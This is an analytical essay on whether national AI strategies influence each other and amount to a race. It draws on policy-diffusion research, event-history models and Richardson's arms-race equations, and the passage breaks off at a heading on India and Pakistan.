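# Do national AI strategies respond to each other, and is the result a race?

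## What national AI strategies are and what counts as a response

A national AI strategy is a government document that deals only with artificial intelligence and covers the whole country. Most observers regard Canada's, published in 2017, as the first, and by the end of 2025 ninety-five countries had one. The documents resemble each other. In nearly all of them, the government promises to support research and commits to ethical use, and in most it also states an ambition to lead the world or its region in AI.

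Governments published dozens of similar AI plans within a few years. They may have been racing, each acting because the others had. They also saw the same technology improve at the same time, and may have chosen the same policies without much thought for each other. Or they may have read each other's plans and borrowed from them without any rivalry.

### Strategies, laws, budgets and military programmes

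Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies in 205 countries, including some outside the UN. They accepted only documents that dealt strictly with AI and applied to the whole country, regardless of title, so "action plans" and "policy frameworks" counted. They excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector, such as Canada's separate AI strategies for its federal civil service and its armed forces.

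A typical strategy has goals (build capacity, attract business), ways to reach them (research centres, university places, AI in public offices) and principles such as privacy and transparency. Spain's 2024 strategy covers training grants and new master's degrees in AI. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) compared 25 countries' strategies under eight headings, including regulation, funding, environmental sustainability and worker retraining. Governments also rewrite their strategies. Canada launched a new one, *AI for All*, in June 2026, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, an online catalogue of AI policies. Faveri and Bhasin find that second-generation strategies give more weight to computing power, control over data and safety.

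Unlike a strategy, which announces intentions, a law creates duties that regulators and courts can enforce. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI. But even the number of laws is a poor measure of how much governments regulate. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) covers only enacted laws in the G20 countries, and it comes with the warning that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

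A strategy is also different from a budget. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, treats its map of strategies as a record of policy intent rather than progress. Public spending is much more concentrated than the strategies are. More than thirty European countries have a strategy, but Britain alone accounts for about $1.6 billion of the $3.7 billion in public AI contracts that Stanford HAI traced in Europe between 2013 and 2024, or about 43 percent.

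Military programmes are even further removed from national AI strategies. Defence ministries run them, usually under separate plans and partly in secret. Only 15 of the 74 strategy texts that Faveri and Bhasin coded list national security as a goal.

A response is a change in one government's policy that would not have happened, or not at that time or in that form, without another government's policy. It can be as small as a copied paragraph on ethics, which takes an afternoon, or as large as a national computing centre, which takes years and a great deal of money. Borrowed wording is therefore weak evidence that governments match each other's spending.

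### The count since 2017

China and Finland followed Canada within the year. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. About twelve countries a year adopted their first strategy up to 2020, and about nine a year have done so since. This slowdown is weak evidence against an accelerating race, because a country can adopt its first strategy only once, so the total must eventually level off whether or not governments are competing.

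Publication dates also cluster. Of the 74 texts, which include updates and leave out most of those not in English, 18 came out in 2019, the busiest year, and 12 in 2024, the next busiest. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, may have contributed to the 2024 peak but came too late to cause the 2019 one. The two peaks also involved different governments. According to Stanford HAI, more than half of the new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies. Countries with recent strategies include Ethiopia, Nigeria, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Costa Rica and Jamaica.

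Other trackers give different totals. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, counts 89 strategies by the end of 2023, only six of them from the least developed countries. Radu counts "more than 80" countries up to mid-2025, which may be a lower number despite the later date. The trackers disagree partly about what to include and partly about when a strategy exists. Stanford HAI lists Mexico and South Africa as still developing theirs, while Faveri and Bhasin list both as having one. The OECD's catalogue counts policy initiatives of every kind, so it includes a municipal ordinance from Escobar in Argentina alongside Canada's national strategy. These differences don't change the broad picture of growth, but they might undermine a statistical study that depends on the exact year of adoption.

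### Influence and coincidence

*Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) defines policy diffusion as a process in which policy choices in one place influence policy choices in others. For example, diffusion occurs when a ministry reads a neighbouring country's AI strategy while drafting its own and changes its plan as a result.

Convergence means only that policies become more alike over time. Many governments now pay for university courses in AI, but each could have decided to do so because employers in its own country complained of a shortage of graduates. Maggetti and Gilardi compare this kind of convergence to people on a street opening their umbrellas because it has started to rain, not because they are copying each other.

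The rain in this comparison stands for a common shock, an event that many governments react to separately, such as the release of ChatGPT. An education ministry that wrote rules on classroom chatbots soon afterwards may have been reacting to what pupils were doing rather than to what a neighbouring country's ministry had decided.

Diffusion can also happen without convergence. A government may watch a neighbour's AI law drive companies away and decide against having one, in which case influence has made the two countries' policies less alike. So similarity is neither necessary for influence nor enough to prove it. Public registers of the AI systems that agencies use, for example, cluster by date and region. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) treats this clustering as compatible with diffusion but not as a test of it. Agencies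 with similar administrative problems and the same limited vocabulary for describing AI might well build similar registers without influencing each other.

One country's policy can influence another's in several ways. One is learning, which means adopting or rejecting a policy because of its results elsewhere. For example, a tax office learns when it buys a chatbot because a neighbouring country's chatbot cut waiting times. Maggetti and Gilardi also count ease of implementation and political support as results, so a minister who copies a policy because it helped a foreign colleague win re-election is learning too.

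Emulation means adopting a policy because peers regard it as appropriate, whatever its results. For example, a drafting team might add a chapter on ethics because every recent strategy has one and its absence would look odd. Maggetti and Gilardi describe this as a shift in the burden of proof from a policy's advocates to its opponents once the policy becomes normal. For the 2019 wave of strategies, emulation is a more plausible explanation than learning, because the oldest strategy was then about two years old and had few results to learn from.

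Competition means changing policy to attract or keep resources that a rival's policy might draw away. Tax rates are the standard example. In AI, a government competes when it offers a data-centre company cheap land and electricity because a neighbouring country has just done so.

Coercion means changing policy under pressure from a more powerful state or organisation. A country that writes an AI law because it needs one to join the EU is under this kind of pressure. Malta's case is less clear. It updated its strategy to align with the EU's AI Act, as Stanford HAI notes, but as a member state it also had a vote on that law. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude coercion from diffusion because they take diffusion to imply that no central actor coordinates the spread of a policy. Other scholars include it. The disagreement matters more for theory than for the question of whether governments respond to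 each other, because a government that gives way to pressure is responding to whoever applied it.

### Three rival answers

One possibility is independent reaction, in which governments mostly acted on their own and their strategies are alike because they faced similar problems. Another is weaker interdependence, in which governments do influence each other, but the influence is one-sided, limited in size, or confined to wording and policy models. The third is an escalating race, in which rivals respond to each other and their responses grow over time because of the other's moves. The answer may differ between countries. Small states could be borrowing text from each other while two large ones race for computer chips.

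The number of strategies is not enough to distinguish between them. Faveri and Bhasin interpret their data as support for diffusion, because the strategies' contents converged faster after 2020, as one would expect if later adopters built on earlier strategies. But they also warn that independent responses at the same moment can look like influence, and they leave the causes of the convergence to later research. Stanford HAI says policy diffusion has played an important part in the spread of strategies, and UNCTAD warns that the AI policies of major economies can narrow other countries' options. Both claims are plausible, but neither organisation offers a test of its claim.

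An escalating race is the most demanding of the three answers. It requires four things to be true at once:

1. Both sides respond. If Washington reacted to every Chinese plan while Beijing ignored the American ones, there would be a worried government but no race.
2. They respond because of the rival, and not because the technology became cheaper or an election brought in a new government.
3. The responses grow. One plan in answer to another is an exchange, and it may stop there.
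4. The responses go beyond what each side would have done anyway.

A government can sincerely cite a rival as its reason for a policy even if the rivalry did not change the policy. For example, a finance minister might cite China in defence of a computing budget, but if parliament would have passed the same budget for the sake of economic growth, the rivalry did not add to the spending. Checking this means estimating what the government would have done without a rival, which nobody can observe directly.

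### Who speaks of an AI race

Most of the talk of a race concerns the United States and China, and much of it is American. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces it to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In July 2025, the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth ("speed wins") and Senator Ted Cruz. Democrats use the language too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong language model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people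 were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

Some of these speakers stand to gain from being believed. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan, attached to requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim, but it doesn't refute it. Many people who believe in the race want it to stop, including analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, who warn that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff".

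Critics of the idea of an AI race dispute different parts of it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and not a weapon, so military competition over it does not fit the traditional definition of an arms race. It allows that nations may well be in a technology race. Several China specialists argue instead that the United States and China want different things. The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, finds no sign that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing on other measures. In Transformer, Kyle Chan of Brookings lists these as efficiency, adoption and integration with the physical world.

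Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is a poor metaphor for AI because there is no finish line. Knowledge also leaks from the leader to the followers, so a country that speeds up tends to speed up its competitors too. These are good arguments against the idea that somebody can win, but weaker ones against the idea that the two governments drive each other on, since rivals can escalate without a finish line or a shared goal. Arbel and Tokson fear a similar escalation. If officials invest in AI as if it were a race, the other side will see the investment as a threat and invest more, and each round will look like proof that the race was real from the start.

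## How to tell influence from coincidence

Two governments can drive each other on only if each one's decisions affect the other's. Researchers who want to show such an effect usually begin by assuming that it doesn't exist. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) did this in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, where they tried to explain why so many countries privatised state companies, opened their markets to foreign capital and became democracies in the late twentieth century. Their null hypothesis, the claim they would keep unless the data contradicted it, was that each government made these changes because of its own circumstances, such as its country's income, its institutions or the party in power.

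Under the null hypothesis, each government decides independently. It can still react to a common shock, such as a fall in transport costs that gives every country more to gain from foreign trade, but not to other governments' decisions. According to Simmons and colleagues, rejecting this hypothesis requires showing that domestic politics and economics alone can't predict when governments adopt a policy.

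Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, express the difference in a simple model. A government replaces its existing policy, i, with a new one, j, if

$$nU_j - mU_i > \frac{C}{p}$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are what each policy is worth to the government, in votes and in progress towards its own aims. The numbers m and n, between 0 and 1, measure how well the old and the new policy work. C is the cost of finding and introducing the new policy, and p is the chance that the reform succeeds. Governments apply this rule whether or not they influence each other. Influence means that some of these numbers depend on what other governments have done.

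Suppose the existing policy is to have no AI strategy. After seeing ChatGPT, many governments may decide that this no longer works, which lowers m in all of them at once, and each may then publish a strategy independently. Or one government's strategy may attract researchers, and a neighbouring government may conclude that strategies work and publish its own. This is learning, because another country's policy has raised the neighbour's n. An observer who sees only the new strategies can't tell which of these happened.

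Braun and Gilardi dislike the term "null hypothesis" because studies commonly find that domestic causes and foreign influence both matter. They prefer "spurious diffusion" for a pattern that looks like diffusion but comes from independent decisions. They point out that spurious diffusion requires a problem with a fairly obvious solution, since governments working separately would otherwise be unlikely to choose the same one. Any government short of AI specialists might think of paying for university places, so finding them in two national AI strategies is weak evidence of influence. An unusual definition or a newly invented type of agency that appears in both would be much better evidence.

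### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in many societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had taken their customs from each other or from a common source. If ten societies copied a custom from one neighbour, they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about what causes it. Researchers call this Galton's problem.

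Galton's problem, the difficulty of telling whether countries acted independently or copied each other, can mislead researchers in either direction. Suppose 30 rich countries have AI strategies, and a researcher concludes that wealth leads governments to write them. If 20 of the 30 copied the other ten, the evidence for the role of wealth is weaker than it looks. But a researcher who notices that the 30 are neighbours, and ignores their wealth, may conclude that they copied each other when they didn't. Braun and Gilardi recount that political scientists long treated the problem as a nuisance that complicated their comparisons. Diffusion researchers try to explain why countries' choices depend on each other.

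### A wave without any influence

Suppose 200 governments ignore each other. The chance that a government without an AI strategy adopts one rises as AI improves, from 2 percent in the first year to 4 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, then falls to 5 percent in the fourth as AI gets less news coverage. About 4 governments would adopt a strategy in the first year, about 8 of the remaining 196 in the second, about 19 of the remaining 188 in the third, and about 8 of the remaining 169 in the fourth.

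The result is a wave of 39 strategies, almost half of them from a single year, much like the real wave between 2017 and 2020. The real wave also began with a handful of countries. *Building an AI World* (2018), a survey by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, listed 18 national and regional strategies by November 2018. Publication peaked in 2019, the third year, and Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020. The imagined total is lower, but raising each of the four probabilities by a quarter brings it to 48.

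The running total in the example goes from 4 to 12, 31 and 39, which is roughly an S-shaped curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flatter end. Simmons and colleagues found the same shape in the spread of privatisation, open capital markets and democracy, and researchers traditionally associate it with diffusion. The imagined governments produced it without any diffusion, so we can't tell influence from coincidence by the shape of the curve.

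Similar contents don't prove influence either. J.P. Singh's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026) describes how Singh's team applied topic modelling to strategies from more than 70 countries and several international bodies. This method groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much each document draws on each group. EU countries clustered around balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around building on existing digital infrastructure. Spain appeared in both clusters. Singh takes these patterns as signs that governments learn from and influence each other. They may well, but EU members also share a market, a body of law and many economic problems, and would probably write similar strategies even if they never read each other's.

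China and the United States did not cluster with any other country. They may still be responding to each other, because the best response to a rival's policy may be a different policy. For example, one government may restrict exports of computer chips, and the other may respond by subsidising its own chip factories.

### The event-history model

Researchers can make progress by comparing governments that faced the same year with different peers. An event-history model follows each government year by year until it adopts a policy, and estimates what raised its chance of doing so:

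$$\text{logit}(h_{it}) = \alpha_t + \beta X_{it} + \rho \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_{j,t-1}$$

On the left, $h_{it}$ is the probability that government i adopts its first strategy in year t, given that it has none yet. The logit converts this probability into the log odds, ln(h/(1 − h)), so the terms on the right can add up to any number without implying a probability below 0 or above 1.

The first term, $\alpha_t$, has a separate value for each year and captures whatever affects all governments equally that year. In the imagined wave, it goes from −3.9 to −3.2, −2.2 and −2.9, and the other two terms are zero.

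$X_{it}$ stands for the government's own circumstances in that year, such as national income, the number of AI researchers in the country or a recent election. The coefficients β measure how much each of these matters.

In the last term, $y_{j,t-1}$ equals 1 if another government, j, had a strategy by the end of the previous year, and 0 if it did not. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much j is assumed to matter to i. If each government's weights add up to 1, the sum is the weighted share of its peers that already have a strategy. The coefficient ρ (rho) measures how strongly governments respond to this share, and the null hypothesis is that ρ equals zero.

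If ρ is 2 and half of a government's peers have adopted a strategy, its log-odds of adopting one rise by 1. This raises a 4 percent chance to about 10 percent. The imagined governments made the same jump between the second and third years for reasons unrelated to peers. The model can separate these two explanations only if some governments had many peers with a strategy in that year and others had few.

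If every government gave the same weight to the same leader, for example to China after its 2017 plan, the sum would be identical for all of them in any given year and $\alpha_t$ would absorb it. The model would then miss that leader's influence. The model also drops each government from the data once it has adopted a strategy, so it can't show whether governments respond to each other repeatedly, as they would in an escalating race.

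### Whose decisions count

Researchers choose the weights to reflect the mechanism they think is at work. For competition, the weights should be large between economic rivals. Simmons and colleagues suggest identifying rivals as countries that sell similar goods to the same customers or, for some kinds of investment, countries with similar credit ratings. They criticise studies that measure only how open a country is to trade, because an open economy faces no new pressure if none of its competitors has changed policy. For AI, the relevant rivals might be countries that bid for the same data centres, which need not be neighbours.

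If governments learn from each other, those whose policy worked should have the most influence. To test this for privatisation, Simmons and colleagues propose comparing growth, investment and deficits in countries that privatised with those in countries that did not. The better the privatisers do by comparison, the more governments should follow them.

Emulation requires a reference group, the countries that a government regards as its peers. Researchers often use a shared language, religion, history or professional network as a proxy for this group. Countries with a common language also tend to trade and exchange information, so researchers can treat the proxy as evidence of emulation only if their model also controls for competition and learning.

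Showing coercion requires a different kind of evidence. The researcher has to identify the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy, and show that the governments that adopted the policy depended on that actor, for example for loans.

The answer can depend on which countries are counted as peers. Simmons and colleagues report a study by Elkins, Guzman and Simmons of bilateral investment treaties, in which governments promise legal protection to each other's investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign when their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. There was also some sign of learning, since more countries signed in years when the treaties were associated with larger inflows of investment. But a shared region, language or colonial history made no difference. Counting only neighbours as peers might have produced a single positive estimate of peer influence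 (ρ) without revealing these differences.

### Why ρ can be wrong

A common shock can produce a positive ρ even when no government influences another. In a hypothetical example, two regions have 50 countries each. A new undersea cable brings fast internet to the first region, and each government there then has a 20 percent chance per year of adopting an AI strategy. In the second region the chance stays at 2 percent. After one year, about ten governments in the first region have a strategy and about one in the second. In the second year, the remaining governments in the first region, which have many adopters around them, again adopt at a higher rate than those in the second, which have few, but the cable explains the difference.

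A researcher who didn't know about the cable and treated countries in the same region as peers would estimate ρ at about 14, although its true value is zero. The year effects $\alpha_t$ don't help, because the shock made the regions differ within the same year. Adding internet speed to X would solve the problem, but researchers can only add causes they have thought of and can measure.

A second kind of error arises when governments choose their own peers. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates it with two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who both gain weight because of their injuries. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weight gain might conclude that one student's weight gain had caused the other's. Similarly, governments that already care about AI may join the same international working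 group and then publish strategies. Their strategies would predict each other even if the group's meetings had no effect.

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show that researchers generally can't separate influence between peers from the similarity that made them peers, unless they make strong assumptions or have measured nearly everything that matters. They also show that an asymmetry in apparent influence can't identify a causal effect. If large countries' strategies predict those of small countries but not the reverse, that doesn't establish that the small countries are following the large ones.

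Researchers can partly address these problems by fixing the weights using data from before the first strategies, when nobody was choosing partners because of AI policy. They can also run placebo tests, which look for influence where there should be none. *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi 2016) describes one by Lloyd, Simmons and Stewart, who found that laws against human trafficking spread between countries with many road connections, presumably because a crackdown in one country diverts traffickers by road into the next. They then checked whether roads also predicted laws on money laundering and on protecting victims, which don't divert anyone by road, and found no such effect. If they had found one, the original result would probably have reflected some general similarity between neighbours.

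An equivalent test for AI would check that the weights that predict AI strategies don't also predict unrelated policies, such as new rules on organ donation. But Gilardi concedes that very few diffusion studies in political science pay any attention to causal inference, and recommends experiments where possible. Researchers can't randomly assign AI strategies to countries, but they can show officials different information about foreign policies and see whether the officials' preferences change.

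### Antismoking laws in 675 cities

The best-known attempt to separate the mechanisms concerns tobacco. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. Their model has the form given above, with a separate variable for each mechanism:

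- For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived under a local law of the same kind.
- For competition, they used the population of nearby cities without such a law, relative to the city's own. A restaurant owner in a small town has more to fear from a smoking ban if there is a large city without one ten miles away.
- For imitation, their name for emulation, they asked whether the nearest larger city had adopted the law.
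- For coercion, they asked whether the state had passed its own law, and whether that law barred cities from passing theirs.

All four seemed to matter when tested one at a time. A city's odds of adopting a law rose by 49 percent when local laws covered another tenth of the state's population, tripled when the nearest larger city adopted one, and fell by 94 percent when a state law barred local action.

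When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms into the same model, the effects of learning and competition shrank by a fifth to a quarter, and the coefficient on imitation fell by more than half. An adoption by the nearest larger city now raised a city's odds of adopting a law by about 58 percent instead of tripling them. Much of what had looked like imitation was due to the spread of the laws across the state. If a study of AI strategies tests only one mechanism, its estimate of that mechanism's effect may likewise include the effects of the others.

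Shipan and Volden also checked whether the variables behaved as expected. A city that wants to look like its larger neighbour should act quickly or lose interest, while economic pressure should last as long as the neighbour's policy does. When they replaced each variable with its value two years earlier, the coefficient on imitation fell again, by almost half, while those on learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Imitation was also strongest in small cities and disappeared at about 1.2 million inhabitants. These patterns make it more likely that the variables measure different things, but they don't rule out common shocks.

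The measure of learning is the weakest because it doesn't capture whether the laws worked. Shipan and Volden call it the "opportunity to learn" and defend it on the grounds that cities rarely repealed these laws and that health researchers later found them effective. This defence would be hard to repeat for AI strategies, because a government looking abroad would have found little evidence that they work. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared countries' digital government and diplomatic capacity before and after they adopted their first AI strategy, and found effects that were small and statistically uncertain.

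### The same indicator for different mechanisms

Few studies separate the mechanisms this carefully. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on policy diffusion from 1990 to 2012 and recorded how each measured the mechanisms it claimed to study. Researchers used geographic proximity to measure learning ten times, emulation eleven times and competition three times. They also used similar positions in a network, such as similar trading partners, to measure all three. One study could therefore find that neighbours adopt similar policies and call it learning, while another could call the same finding emulation.

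In the articles that Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed, only 18 of the 47 indicators used for learning measured whether the policy had succeeded elsewhere, although learning by definition depends on results. Emulation was measured worst. Researchers used almost every available indicator for it, and newer articles were no more consistent than older ones. Maggetti and Gilardi recommend measuring one mechanism well instead of several badly.

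Writing on AI strategies has the same problem. Shared topics can't show whether a government copied a policy because it worked (learning) or because its peers had it (emulation), yet Singh, for instance, presents clusters of similar topics as evidence of both. Gilardi suggests testing for emulation indirectly, by looking in political debates for the shift in the burden of proof that emulation implies.

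### Four questions for a single case

A model of many countries can't show why one particular government acted. Suppose a government announces a national computing centre eight weeks after its neighbour announced one. An investigator can ask whether the drafters knew of the neighbour's announcement, whether they cited it, whether they had time to react to it, and whether domestic causes alone made the centre likely.

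Interviews and drafting records may show that officials had read the neighbour's plan. If they hadn't, the idea could still have reached them indirectly. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* notes that international organisations and consultants carry policies between governments, and the two ministries may have hired the same firm. Governments can also compete without reading each other's plans, since a minister may know only that a large employer has started to consider the neighbouring country.

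Mentions of other countries are an unreliable sign of influence, because a minister seeking money has good reason to cite a rival, and officials who copy text from another strategy may prefer not to name the source. A reference to another country in an early internal draft is therefore stronger evidence of influence than one in a speech.

Timing is better at ruling influence out than at establishing it. Eight weeks is enough to add a paragraph or bring forward an announcement, but not to plan a computing centre. If the June announcement named a site, a supplier and a budget, most of the work must have started before the neighbour's announcement, though the neighbour may still have affected the date. But governments sometimes act in anticipation of a competitor's move, so the investigator needs to know when officials first heard of the neighbour's intentions, which may have been long before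 the public did.

The hardest question is whether domestic causes explain the decision, which applies the null hypothesis of Simmons and colleagues to one country. If universities had been asking for the centre for three years and the finance ministry had set money aside in January, the government would probably have built it anyway. If the ministry had refused the request in January and approved it in May, with no election or budget change between, the case for influence would be much stronger. A comparison with similar countries whose neighbours announced nothing could strengthen it further.

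### The missing study of AI strategies

Nobody appears to have published an event-history model of national AI strategies, though researchers have tested how AI laws spread among US states. Faveri and Bhasin measure how similar the texts of national strategies are but don't examine why governments adopted them when they did. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues use adoption dates, but they treat the strategy as a possible cause of later changes and don't study what caused it. A Cambridge project, the Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance*, aims to explain how AI policies spread and how the features of policies and countries affect this, but its outline gives no results.

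Such a model would need a reliable date for each country's first strategy and would have to include countries that have none. The publication date may be a poor guide to when a country made the decision, since drafting can take years. A researcher would also have to decide whether an unfunded strategy counts as adoption, because only nine of the 18 early strategies in CIFAR's survey were fully funded.

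The model would also need yearly data on each country's income, research capacity and politics. Ready-made indices of AI capacity are risky to use. For example, one of the measures that Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues built includes a count of national AI policy initiatives, so using it to predict strategies would be partly circular. The weights could use trade and investment data to identify competitors, and shared languages and memberships to approximate reference groups. Weights for learning would be harder to build, because there is no agreed measure of whether an AI strategy has succeeded.

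Even with perfect data, the number of countries limits how many factors a model can include. Shipan and Volden had roughly 500 adoptions, while fewer than a hundred countries had a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each coefficient in the model. By that standard, the AI strategies would support at most nine coefficients, and estimating a separate effect for each year from 2017 to 2025 would use all nine, leaving none for domestic causes or foreign peers. A smooth time trend would need fewer coefficients, and Shipan and Volden got much the same results when they used one.

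Researchers could also pool several kinds of policy, as Shipan and Volden did with three kinds of law. They could record when each country first promised public computing power, a safety programme or rules on data, which would give several events per country instead of only the date of its first strategy. They could use the texts that Faveri and Bhasin coded, but would first have to add the 11 strategies left out because they were not in English.

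## Action-reaction models of arms races

The event-history model stops tracking a government once it has adopted a policy, but a race would consist mostly of what happens afterwards, as two governments raise their efforts year after year. The standard model of that process comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began trying to describe the causes of war in equations during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the model's role in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

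### Richardson's equations

Let x be one country's level of arms and y its rival's. Richardson assumed that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay - mx + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = bx - ny + h$$

The left-hand sides, dx/dt and dy/dt, are the speeds at which the two countries' arms grow, for example in warships per year.

The first term on the right is the reaction to the rival. The reaction coefficient a is the number of units the first country adds each year for every unit its rival has. If a is 0.1 and the rival has 50 warships, the first country builds 5 a year in response. The coefficient b is the corresponding number for the rival's reaction to the first country.

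The second term, −mx, stands for the costs of a country's own fleet, which Richardson called fatigue. Warships need crews and repairs, and voters might prefer to spend the money on something else, so a country with a large fleet adds to it more slowly or lets it shrink. If m is 0.5, a fleet of 20 ships lowers growth by 10 ships a year. The rival's cost coefficient is n.

The constants g and h represent motives that don't depend on the rival's current arms, such as an old territorial dispute. Richardson called them grievances, and they can be negative between friendly countries.

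Richardson's model doesn't include decision-making. He described the equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He also left much of their meaning open. Smith notes that the coefficient m could measure economic exhaustion, the speed at which a country moves towards a level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, so an estimate of m can't distinguish between them.

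### Mutual response without escalation

Arms stop changing when both growth rates are zero, which means that mx = ay + g and ny = bx + h. The second condition gives y = (bx + h)/n. Putting this into the first and multiplying by n gives mnx = abx + ah + ng, and therefore

$$x^* = \frac{ah + ng}{mn - ab}$$

The same steps for the rival give y* = (bg + mh)/(mn − ab).

The two countries settle at these levels only if mn > ab. Suppose the first country acquires one extra warship and keeps it. The rival eventually raises its own level by b/n, and the first country responds with a further ab/mn. Each round of responses is ab/mn times the size of the one before, so the responses die out if ab is smaller than mn and keep growing if it is larger.

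The table shows what happens when both countries have the same costs (m = n = 0.5) and the same grievances (g = h = 10).

| Reaction of first country (a) | Reaction of rival (b) | First country's level | Rival's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 36 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | no stable level | no stable level |

Weak reactions of 0.1 add a quarter to the arms each side would hold if neither reacted to the other. Reactions of 0.4 multiply those arms by five, because ab is then 0.16, not far below mn, which is 0.25. At 0.6, ab is 0.36, which exceeds mn, and the arms grow without limit. Two countries that start at 20 then reach about 98 after five years, 226 after ten and 787 after twenty.

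Mutual response is therefore not the same as escalation. At 0.4, both countries respond strongly to each other, but their levels eventually stop rising. Starting from 20, each adds 7.6 units in the first year, 6.9 in the second and 6.2 in the third. At 0.6, the yearly additions are 12.6, 13.9 and 15.4. Because the level rises in both cases, an observer can tell them apart only by checking whether the additions are shrinking or growing, and a few years of data may not be enough.

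An arms race that levels off can still be very wasteful. With a reaction coefficient of 0.4, 80 of each side's 100 units exist only because of the rivalry. If only the first country reacts, it ends up with 36 units instead of 20, but this is not a race because the rival builds only what it would have built alone.

Arms levels that would otherwise settle can start to oscillate if both countries act on old figures. Faria and Martynyuk (2026) prove in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* that this happens once the delay passes a threshold, which is a third as long as an earlier researcher had calculated. With reactions of 0.4 in the example above, the threshold is about 21 months, less time than many large building projects take. But their model assumes that each country's information about its own arms is also delayed. If each country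 knows its own level immediately, as a finance ministry should, delayed information about the rival can't destabilise arms levels as long as mn exceeds ab.

### Why rising budgets don't prove a reaction

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations predict when ab exceeds mn, and Richardson took this as support for the model.

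Smith explains that the support is weak because two countries' budgets may look the same as in a real race even when a and b are zero, meaning that neither country reacts to the other. Spending can grow exponentially in both because each has a powerful arms industry that lobbies for more every year, or because both fear a third country, which is a common shock.

Later researchers therefore tried to estimate a and b directly. They usually test whether a rival's spending last year helps predict the change in a country's spending this year, after controlling for the country's own previous spending. They treat a positive and statistically significant coefficient on the rival's spending as evidence of a reaction.

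The result of a test can depend on whether the researcher measures military spending in dollars or as a share of national income, which exchange rate converts the currencies, and how many years of delay the equation allows. Smith notes that if a test fails, the model may be wrong or the researcher may have measured the wrong thing. A researcher can also keep changing the equation until it supports what they already believed.

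### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey should be a good case for the model. They are neighbours with disputes over Cyprus, airspace and territorial waters, they have come close to war several times, and in 1985 Greece officially named Turkey a principal threat.

Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found a long-run link between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model requires. The link is a form of cointegration, meaning that the two series wander over time without drifting permanently apart. This can happen if only one country adjusts to the other, or if both follow a third factor.

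Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, modelled the rivalry as a repeated game instead of using Richardson's equations. In each period, each country chooses a high or a low share of military spending. Under tit-for-tat, each would copy the other's previous choice. The data were inconsistent with this for both countries, but consistent with each choosing independently. Each country tended to keep whichever share it had, which Sola and colleagues attribute to bureaucratic and political inertia.

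Karamanis and Kechrinioti (2023), in *The Greek-Turkish rivalry*, reached a similar conclusion with data from 1960 to 2020. They used four measures of arms build-up and found that an unexpected rise in one country's spending had no effect on the other's. But several earlier studies they review did find a race. One, by Tütüncü and Şahingöz, places it in 1975–1990 and again in 2000–2014, while another author thinks that any race ended in the 1980s. Some of these results probably depend on the method used, since they differ so much for the same two countries.

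### India and Pakistan

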